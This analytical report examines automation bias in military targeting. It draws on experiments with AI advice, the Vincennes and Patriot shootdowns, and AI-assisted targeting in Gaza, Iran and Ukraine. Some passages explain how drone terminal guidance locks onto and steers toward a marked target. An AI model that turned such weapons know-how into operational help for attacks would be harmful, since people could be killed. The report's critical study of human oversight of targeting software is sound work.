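In every experiment that counted responses to bad advice, some people followed it, though the rates differed widely. The Israeli experiments addressed a different question by comparing software with human analysts, and found aversion to the software. These findings are compatible, because a person can trust software less than they trust a colleague and still trust it too much.

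### Why reliance goes up or down

The available choices may explain part of the difference. In the aircraft task, people must choose between two identifications, so someone in doubt has no safe option and may as well take the advice. Someone in doubt about a strike can refuse it, so some of what looks like distrust of software may be reluctance to attack on uncertain information, which the law of war requires anyway. An operator defending a base against incoming rockets has no safe option either, so she might behave more like the people identifying aircraft.

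The stakes also differ. The Israeli scenarios described harm to civilians, while calling an aircraft hostile in the survey's scenario kills nobody. Other evidence suggests that soldiers become warier of machines when lives depend on the result. According to a Brookings article on American troops and AI, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found in 2017 that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. Drone operators in particular contested that finding. It also concerned trust in an aircraft, and a soldier can distrust a drone but still accept a label on a screen.

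People's confidence in their own ability seems to matter more consistently. Participants who had done well in the aircraft practice switched less, regardless of what they were told about the AI's testing. They had learned from feedback in practice how good they were, but nobody told them during the test whether the advice was right, so they couldn't discover that the software was wrong half the time. An operator who never learns what was in a building she approved as a target can't discover the software's errors either.

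Time pressure probably increases reliance on AI advice, but the aircraft experiments cannot isolate its effect. In the harder rounds, people had less time and could see less, and these rounds always came after the easier ones. Any of these differences could have caused the extra switching. If hidden features were the cause, giving an operator another minute with the same blurred image would not help her.

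The proportion of wrong advice limits what any of these experiments can find. If the software were always right, people could err only by rejecting its advice, which would count as aversion, and if it were always wrong, they could err only by following it. An experimenter can therefore produce a lot of either error by changing how often the advice is wrong. Estimating what would happen in a real headquarters requires knowing how often its software errs and whether the operators can see the errors.

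### Military experience and knowledge of AI

The West Point experiment comes closest to separating the effect of military background from that of AI knowledge. Cadets were more likely than civilians to resist wrong advice, even after Kahn and colleagues controlled for background in AI, attitudes to it, practice score, age and sex. Their estimate implies that a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times those of a comparable civilian (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.8). Background in AI had almost no effect after they controlled for being a cadet.

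Knowledge of AI may still matter. Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rises and then falls as people learn more about it, but the model in the West Point paper fits only a steady rise or fall and could miss such a curve. West Point also teaches its cadets about AI, so part of the effect of that teaching may appear in the model as an effect of being a cadet.

The cadets were not experienced soldiers either. They were about 22 years old and had not yet become officers. They also differed from the public in many other ways. They had much better practice scores, and all of them attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when AI tools were less common. They may also have made less effort, because they had less reason to take the task seriously than cadets whose course director had invited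 them. Someone who clicks at random to finish a survey will often "follow" wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

The Israeli experiments cannot settle the matter because all the participants were in the military. According to the reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is accurate, a commander choosing reviewers would have to consider their attitudes to the enemy as well as their skill.

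Measuring attitudes to AI is a poor substitute for testing judgment. A Brookings article describes an experiment which found that American troops' willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Commanders can learn from such answers what soldiers would like from a system. At West Point, however, general trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, and average trust scores were nearly the same for cadets (0.61) and civilians (0.59).

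None of these experiments, as reported, compared people by their skill at flying, steering or aiming, so the cadets' advantage is not evidence that manual skill carries over to reviewing targets. If anything in their background helped, it was more likely the ability to recognise aircraft and question advice, both of which an army can teach in a classroom.

### Twelve minutes at a screen

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for anyone to tire or grow bored, and it did not give people a long run of good advice before the first error. In the laboratory experiments on complacency, steady automation led people to stop checking. At 30 targets an hour, software that errs once in 100 targets would average one error every three hours and twenty minutes. An operator might see no errors all morning, and these experiments with AI advice provide little evidence of how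 carefully she would check the hundredth target.

The aircraft task also made people judge the aircraft before they saw the advice. An operator whose screen already shows a label may never make that independent judgement, so her error rate could be higher than the cadets' low rate. But survey participants have no colleague to ask, no second sensor to check and no real family at risk, all of which might make an operator more careful.

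The Australian Army has supported research on "vision AI", a kind of software that does show its labels first. The Australian Army Research Centre describes it as software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen, provided that they belong to a category in its digital library. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper, examines how such tools affect soldiers' choices. In an article on the same question, the Centre describes the pessimists' worry that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. It also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern about "moral deskilling", that people may lose the ability to make moral judgments if software takes away their practice.

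Experiments that ask people to choose an action can show whether a label changes their choice. To show that it improves the choice, researchers need cases with a defensible right answer, including some where the label is wrong and some where it is missing. There is less evidence about missing labels than about wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong labels might still overlook a vehicle that the software did not outline.

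## Accident investigations: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Unlike the participants in those experiments, the trained American crews who shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly aircraft in 2003 believed they were under attack. They were using highly automated air-defence weapons. Investigators later reconstructed these events, the 1988 one almost minute by minute.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

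On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combines radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to. The captain had to turn a key before the missiles could launch, which put him in the loop.

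Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could compare what the crew said with the ship's data tapes.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | Began tracking it as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
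| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same civilian code | Announced a military code and an F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | About 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Kept sending warnings; the captain held fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report a descent soon afterwards |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Fired; later reported 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

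The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew ran the fight. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and it did not answer the warnings.

The first serious mistake concerned IFF ("identification friend or foe"), equipment that sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. The sailor in charge of identification aimed the query at the airfield as Flight 655 took off. The equipment did not follow a moving aircraft by itself, and he left it aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since radio signals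 were travelling unusually far that day. A crew member then added the label "F-14" to the track on the large shared screen, although the ship's main computer had recorded only the civilian code.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to engage at 20 miles. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no live data of his own, so his agreement rested on the same mistaken identification. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles Rogers waited, because nobody had detected the radar signals he expected from a fighter.

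### Why the crew believed the aircraft was descending

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the sailor who relayed tracking information began calling out that it was losing altitude. His own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations, such as that the sailor may have confused range with altitude on his display, or called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes. The specialists arrived only after the formal hearing had closed, and the record doesn't establish which explanation is right.

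Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking them, although a console directly in front of him would have shown the climb. The adviser had served on the ship for five years and was fully qualified. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the boats and generally left others to read the consoles.

The error therefore came from the crew, who replaced the computer's correct altitude and code with wrong ones. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, class the Aegis case as a bias against automation. This goes a little too far, because there is no sign that the crew distrusted the computer; they trusted each other and didn't look at it.

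However, the equipment made the mistakes easier to make. The large screens could not show altitude, so anyone checking it had to read a number on a smaller display. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that the way armed forces buy weapons and develop their software contributes to accidents.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the matter. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crowe is probably right that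 the descent reports were not enough by themselves, since Rogers had already announced his intention to shoot. The false F-14 label came earlier and influenced what followed.

### A Tornado on its way home

The Patriot crews of 2003 did accept a machine's mistake. On the night of 22 March, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found this sequence:

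1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before take-off and found it working. It later failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
2. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used.
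3. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.
4. A symbol on the radar screen indicated that such a missile was coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer.
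5. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it lacked its own link to headquarters. The crew, not the weapon itself, launched the missile, and they followed the rules of engagement.

The Patriot crew could also have waited. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, they could have been killed while waiting. They had also been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

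The crew followed a wrong recommendation, which fits the definition of automation bias, but it is less clear that they were careless. They did make a check, but a fault in the aircraft made the result misleading. They had no wider picture of the airspace, so they had little else to compare the symbol with. The inquiry thought such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

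### The Navy jet

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a military investigation found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. Soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures. Central Command's published summary did not explain the misidentification or detail the violations.

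The findings took more than 20 months to appear, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. In the meantime, Riggs (2004) asked in the television investigation *Blue On Blue* whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to the shootdown.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot classed one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classed as an anti-radiation missile, so White's jet must have been the one classed as a ballistic missile. The panel's full report is classified, and in its public summary the panel acknowledges that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

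These findings do not establish how long the crews had, which options they considered or what each person did. The F/A-18 case therefore tells us much less than the Tornado case about how operators judge a machine. It does show that two batteries can make the same mistake, so agreement between crews with the same equipment may be weak evidence that they are right.

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic" and said crews had learned to trust the software. The panel accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But over 30 days Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace.

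With those numbers, a large share of warnings can be false even when the software is very accurate. If it mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all warnings would be wrong. A crew that had learned to trust the software because it was right about 9,999 aircraft in 10,000 would be badly prepared for how often its warnings were false.

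The panel also counted a third incident, in which the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. One case proves little, but it suggests that people who can fly a combat aircraft can also misjudge a target.

### Drills and expertise

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote about the shootdowns. His publisher, the research institute CNAS (2017), says he led an internal Army effort on the subject and attributes the accidents to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

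In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes the human part of the problem to a lack of expertise. The Army had trained crews in drills and console routines, which did not teach them to judge when the system was wrong. He wanted the Army to give operators a role in which they could really supervise the automation, and to expect much more expertise of them.

A drill teaches an operator which action follows which symbol, and instructors can easily measure how fast she performs it. An expert would also know that a friendly jet whose IFF is not working, descending towards its own base, can produce the same symbol as a missile. The British inquiry supports Hawley on this point. It found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms, so more hours of it would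 not have corrected these gaps.

Console drill consists of fast, practised actions at a control panel, so it is the closest thing to manual skill in a Patriot crew's job. If Hawley is right, this skill did not carry over to judging the software, even though crews practised it on the same equipment they used in war. Flying skill is even less related to the task. A pilot's knowledge of how aircraft behave might have helped someone recognise a Tornado on its approach, but air-defence crews could learn that without flying.

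The Vincennes case is evidence that expertise alone does not prevent mistakes. The adviser who failed to check the altitude was one of the most experienced people in the room, and he knew how to read the number. Crist pointed to Rogers's decision to move his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and leave a less experienced one in that officer's usual place, which removed a second check on the reports.

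An expert Patriot crew might also have fired on the Tornado. They would have had the same minute to decide, seen the same symbol and received no IFF reply from the aircraft. Knowing that the software could be wrong would have given them a reason to wait, but nothing on the screen would have shown whether it was wrong this time. Hawley's remedy therefore depends partly on the engineers and planners who decide what a crew can see.

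### What changed, and what happened later

The Defense Science Board similarly called for more operator control over Patriot's main actions, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army continued to revise the software. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports that the Army ran a user test of a new version between May 2012 and January 2013.

Evidence about the crews is less encouraging. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed Patriot soldiers for a 2019 study, and 16 years after the shootdowns the soldiers still ranked poor understanding of the system as the greatest danger to a mission. This closely resembles Hawley's complaint, but the interviews did not test whether crews had become better at recognising false alarms.

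After the Vincennes inquiry, the defence secretary announced that the services would modify Aegis displays and test operators' psychological readiness for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the Navy's approach to Aegis favours the human, while the Army's approach to Patriot favours the system. They add that mishaps remain possible under either approach, especially when people are under stress.

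In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second one. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some of them systemic. The crew had just faced a volley of drones and missiles that came earlier than expected. One accident in 36 years of Aegis operations since the Vincennes would not prove that the Navy's reforms failed, and nobody can tell from the accident record alone how many accidents the reforms prevented.

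### Reading an accident backwards

Investigations are good at establishing a sequence of events when machines have recorded it. Without the tapes, the public might still believe that Flight 655 was diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe's first account had the aircraft diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one such memory to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

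The Vincennes's tapes were good, but they did not record what Rogers and his adviser did at their consoles. Researchers can also interpret the same record differently. Other work on the Vincennes had concentrated on stress, but a 1992 thesis listed by The Black Vault re-examined the case in terms of organisation and circumstances.

Researchers cannot calculate error rates from accident investigations alone, because these begin after a disaster. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, discusses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns alongside the loss of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Comparing these cases can reveal recurring mistakes. But to calculate how well crews tell false targets from real ones, researchers would also need to count every time a crew doubted a symbol on the display and correctly held fire, and those occasions rarely lead to an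 inquiry.

An investigator also cannot say what another crew would have done, although the Vincennes inquiry comes unusually close. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Some of its crew thought it was a civilian flight, and its captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. He considered its course, its lack of radar signals, past experience and what an F-14 could do to a ship. Weighing these factors required knowledge but no steering or aiming. However, the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides was not in a gun battle, so a wrong judgement would have been less dangerous for its captain than Rogers believed it would be for him.

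That difference is easy to forget in hindsight. A reader who knows that 290 civilians were aboard will notice that an officer said "possible" commercial aircraft, and will wonder why Rogers responded only by raising a hand. But Rogers had been warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and he knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake the year before. If the aircraft had been an F-14 and Rogers had waited, investigators would have asked why he ignored a military code, a closing course and a series of unanswered warnings.

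## AI targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Fogarty's team could check what the Vincennes's crew remembered against the ship's data tapes. Nobody outside the armed forces can do that for the attacks that software helped to plan in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. Investigators can use missile fragments and satellite images to establish what hit a building, but not what a person saw on a screen before approving the attack. Officials have said who had the authority to decide, but most of what is known about how long people looked and what they checked comes from anonymous witnesses.

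### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. They said that early in the war an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that the army had examined a sample by hand and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

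The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. According to Outlook India, the military says people carry out each step, with analysts identifying targets, authorised officers approving them, and the commanders running the operation making the final decision to attack.

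These accounts conflict over what Lavender did, but in both a person approves the target. That approval can consist of an officer spending 20 seconds confirming that a voice on the phone is male. This check would catch a woman carrying her husband's phone, but not a man whom the program had confused with a militant of the same name. In signal detection terms, the officer's sensitivity to the second kind of error would be close to zero.

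Six officers' accounts are too few to establish how typical those 20 seconds were, and the army has not published the sample behind the 10 percent figure. The officers may also have wanted to blame the machine, although they were describing their own side's carelessness. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were warier of software than of human analysts, but a survey cannot show how officers behaved when they had a queue of real targets to review.

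If the figures are right, a staff shortage is a poor explanation for the haste. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, 26 officers would need about a month, and an army at war could probably find 26 officers. However, requests may come in bursts, and a man located at night may have moved by morning.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls the reporting on Lavender "politically contested" but thinks it illustrates the danger that some options never reach the person deciding, which he distinguishes from automation bias. An officer who receives one name can question it, but cannot compare it with targets the program ranked lower or with a proposal to wait.

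Talbert would require software to show competing explanations and its own uncertainty. He would also hide its confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and require the person who authorises a strike to give a one-sentence reason for it. Hiding only the score is a weak measure because the reviewer still sees the software's recommendation. His argument about screen design is more persuasive. If questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, a tired officer will tend to approve.

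### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Its staff used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders.

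The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* recounts a Washington Post report from March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly and that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement is official, but it doesn't describe how anyone used that authority.

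The review time per target can't be calculated from the claimed pace alone, because Central Command has not published the number of reviewers. If each target received one review during those 24 hours, and the reviewers shared the work equally and did nothing else, the time per target was 1.44 minutes (1,440 minutes divided by 1,000 targets) multiplied by the number of reviewers on duty.

| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Minutes per target |
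|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 72 |

If two people had to check every target separately, these times would halve. But the staff must have prepared many of the targets before the strikes began. Ten reviewers working around the clock for five days beforehand would have had 72 minutes for each target. The number of strikes is therefore weak evidence that people reviewed the targets hastily.

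There is more direct evidence of haste, but it comes from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that President Trump's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in previous conflicts, including assessing whether each target suited the operation's objectives. Nobody has said how much time staff spent on any one building.

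### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the places struck on the first morning. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, on land that had once been part of it.

There is good physical evidence that the missile was American and that the school building was recognisably separate from the compound. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. Reuters also matched the walls, trees and utility poles in a video of the missile to satellite images of the area (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes satellite images in which separate entrances to the school appear by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. An image from December 2025, published in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's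 research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), shows people standing in front of the walled-off school.

Officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg said the school became a target while the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed some of the changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that study the risk to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

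The same officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true, since the staff may have relied on a check that Maven did not perform. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was current, they showed automation bias.

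Palantir has since added functions that re-examine intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. One person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. These checks should help, but they also give reviewers a better excuse not to look at the images themselves.

The officials' account does not show that the school would have survived without AI. The mistake was in the database before Maven used it, and a planner working from the same record without software could have chosen the same building. Software may have contributed by letting staff prepare more targets with less time for each. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that intelligence officers are expected to check older targeting data against newer imagery or other data. That check was the obvious chance to catch the error, and it required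 someone who could recognise a playground from above. The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 did so through intelligence work rather than flying.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which people with such an eye outperformed software. An AI system watching a hotel's cameras failed to track a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered. When another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by a slight unevenness in his walk. This is a single anecdote, but the skill it describes is visual, and the analyst looked again only after the other sensor's signal.

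### What the inquiries have established

The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike has not publicly established anything about AI or human review. In March, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. KEYT reported in July that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on failures going back years. In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The report does not appear to have been released since.

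On 17 September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council said it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission used satellite images, video and interviews with 73 people for its report, which also covered Iran's repression of its own citizens. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council, and Central Command has denied responsibility for Lamerd.

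The mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". This is consistent with the explanation of an outdated database, because people can deliberately aim at a building while believing it is a barracks. The mission inferred the aim from repeated hits and based the mental element of the crime on recklessness, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. The United States did not answer the mission's requests, so the mission is unlikely to have seen what was on any reviewer's screen.

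The counts of the dead at the school differ:

- The UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, and Minab's prosecutor gave 156, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, a newsletter article.
- Iranian state media gave 168 dead, most of them children, in The Korea Times' account. KEYT instead quotes them as reporting 168 children and 14 adults, which would make 182.
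- Iran's Foreign Ministry claimed more than 170 schoolchildren.
- American outlets gave at least 165 (OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026)) and at least 175 (The Intercept) in March, and about 180 (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)) in May.

The mission's lower figure is probably the best because it came later and from investigators who worked for neither side. It also fits the mission's total of at least 178 dead across the two attacks, including 22 at Lamerd.

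On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told its members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

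Her point is close to Roff and Moyes's premise about the "fire" button, and the officials' account of Minab is consistent with it. But she testified as an expert on AI governance, not as a witness to the strike, so the hearing added an argument about Minab but no new evidence. Mysyshyn's own example was Ukraine, where she said AI had cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes.

### Selecting a target instead of steering to it

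Much of the software in Ukraine's small attack drones is built for a narrower task than Maven. A pilot flying one of these drones by hand watches its video and steers until it explodes. The radio link often fails just before that, because a jammer near the target blocks the signal or because the drone has dropped behind a building or hill. Terminal guidance software takes over steering for this last stretch.

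The pilot flies towards the target, marks it on the video with a box and confirms. The software then looks for the same pattern in each new frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre of the picture, and turns the drone to bring it back. The drone carries on even if the link drops. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* describes taking over for the "last mile", after the operator has picked the object, as the usual role of AI in both sides' drones until recently. The interceptor drones that Ukraine's defence ministry announced in June divide the work in the same way.

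The operator no longer needs the hardest part of the manual skill, but must commit to a target earlier and with a worse picture. Through a camera that covers 100 degrees with 720 pixels, a six-metre truck seen from the side is about 6 pixels wide at 300 metres and about 60 at 30 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. A pilot steering by hand can use those seconds to notice a red cross and turn away, as long as the link holds. An operator who has confirmed the target at 300 metres can turn the drone away only if the design allows an abort and the drone can still receive the command.

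Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The estimate comes from the field rather than a controlled trial, and the older drones without it may have faced different jamming and targets.

The hit rate also measures whether a drone reaches the object that someone selected. If operators select the wrong object 5 times in 100 and 15 percent of drones hit, 100 drones produce 15 hits, about one of them on a wrong object. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 75 percent, they produce 75 hits, about four of them on wrong objects. The number of wrong objects hit rises, although their share of all hits stays the same.

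Training should take less time when operators don't have to learn the final dive, but there appears to be no public measurement of how much less. Nobody seems to have compared the targets chosen by skilled manual pilots with those chosen by operators who learned on guided drones. Ukrainian units could do this with flight videos they already have. Analysts who did not know who flew each mission would judge whether the target was valid and whether the operator could have known. They would have to compare missions of similar difficulty, since commanders probably give the hardest ones to the best pilots.

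### Drones that chose for themselves

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July relied more on software, which apparently had to choose a target at a petrol station, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured.

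The evidence that no person made the final choice is largely physical. The drone had cameras but apparently no antenna for an operator's signals. Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* adds that it flew with about five others and that none emitted radio signals. Rzeczpospolita notes that a missing antenna would prove little by itself, because a drone can also follow a preprogrammed route. The stronger evidence is an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer containing pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

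The published summaries of the New York Times investigation differ on where that computer came from. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) places it in the wreckage. The Insider describes computers in other Russian drones, and Rzeczpospolita says the newspaper's reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If the code came from one of those drones, investigators are assuming that the fatal drone carried the same software, which is likely for drones of one type over one city. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, and Ukrainian specialists examined the code. Bondar said this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold.

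The drone was an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but people had made the decision that mattered most to the victims: to attack a petrol station in a city. An operator approving the final dive would only have chosen between a tank and a pump. The drone made a steering error, so a pilot with good manual skill might have avoided the building and hit the propane, which would have made the attack more successful and possibly deadlier.

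Much weaker evidence supports a 10 June report that Ukrainian forces used ten "Terminator" drones that identified and attacked targets with nobody in the loop. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the drones lost their communications link and then relied on onboard AI. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Homeland Security Newswire cites no wreckage, document or official confirmation for this, and a developer has a reason to advertise what drones can do.

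If the claim is true, it matters when the operators chose the targets. A drone that loses its link after someone has marked a vehicle is still carrying out a person's choice, but one that searches for a vehicle after losing its link has become an autonomous weapon. An enemy jammer may have caused that change. Commanders who send such drones into heavy jamming can expect this, so their judgment before launch has to cover whatever the software may find.

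### Records that remain secret

| | Gaza | Iran | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve the target? | Yes: official statements and unnamed officers | Yes: official statement | With terminal guidance, yes: official statement on interceptors. At Zaporizhzhia, only the general location: physical evidence |
| How long did the person look? | About 20 seconds: unnamed officers | Not public | Not public |
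| How often was the software wrong? | About 10 percent: unnamed officers | Not public | Not public |
| How often did people reject its proposals? | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The most useful missing number would be the override rate, the share of the software's proposals that people reject. But it would be of little use unless somebody also found out afterwards what was at each location.

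Decision logs could record which images a reviewer opened, how long she spent on them, what warnings she saw and what she changed. A log from Minab might show whether anyone opened a recent picture of the school. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published such a log, or the number of anomalies that Maven's new functions found. If those functions have re-examined the first day's targets, that number might roughly indicate how many other records were out of date.

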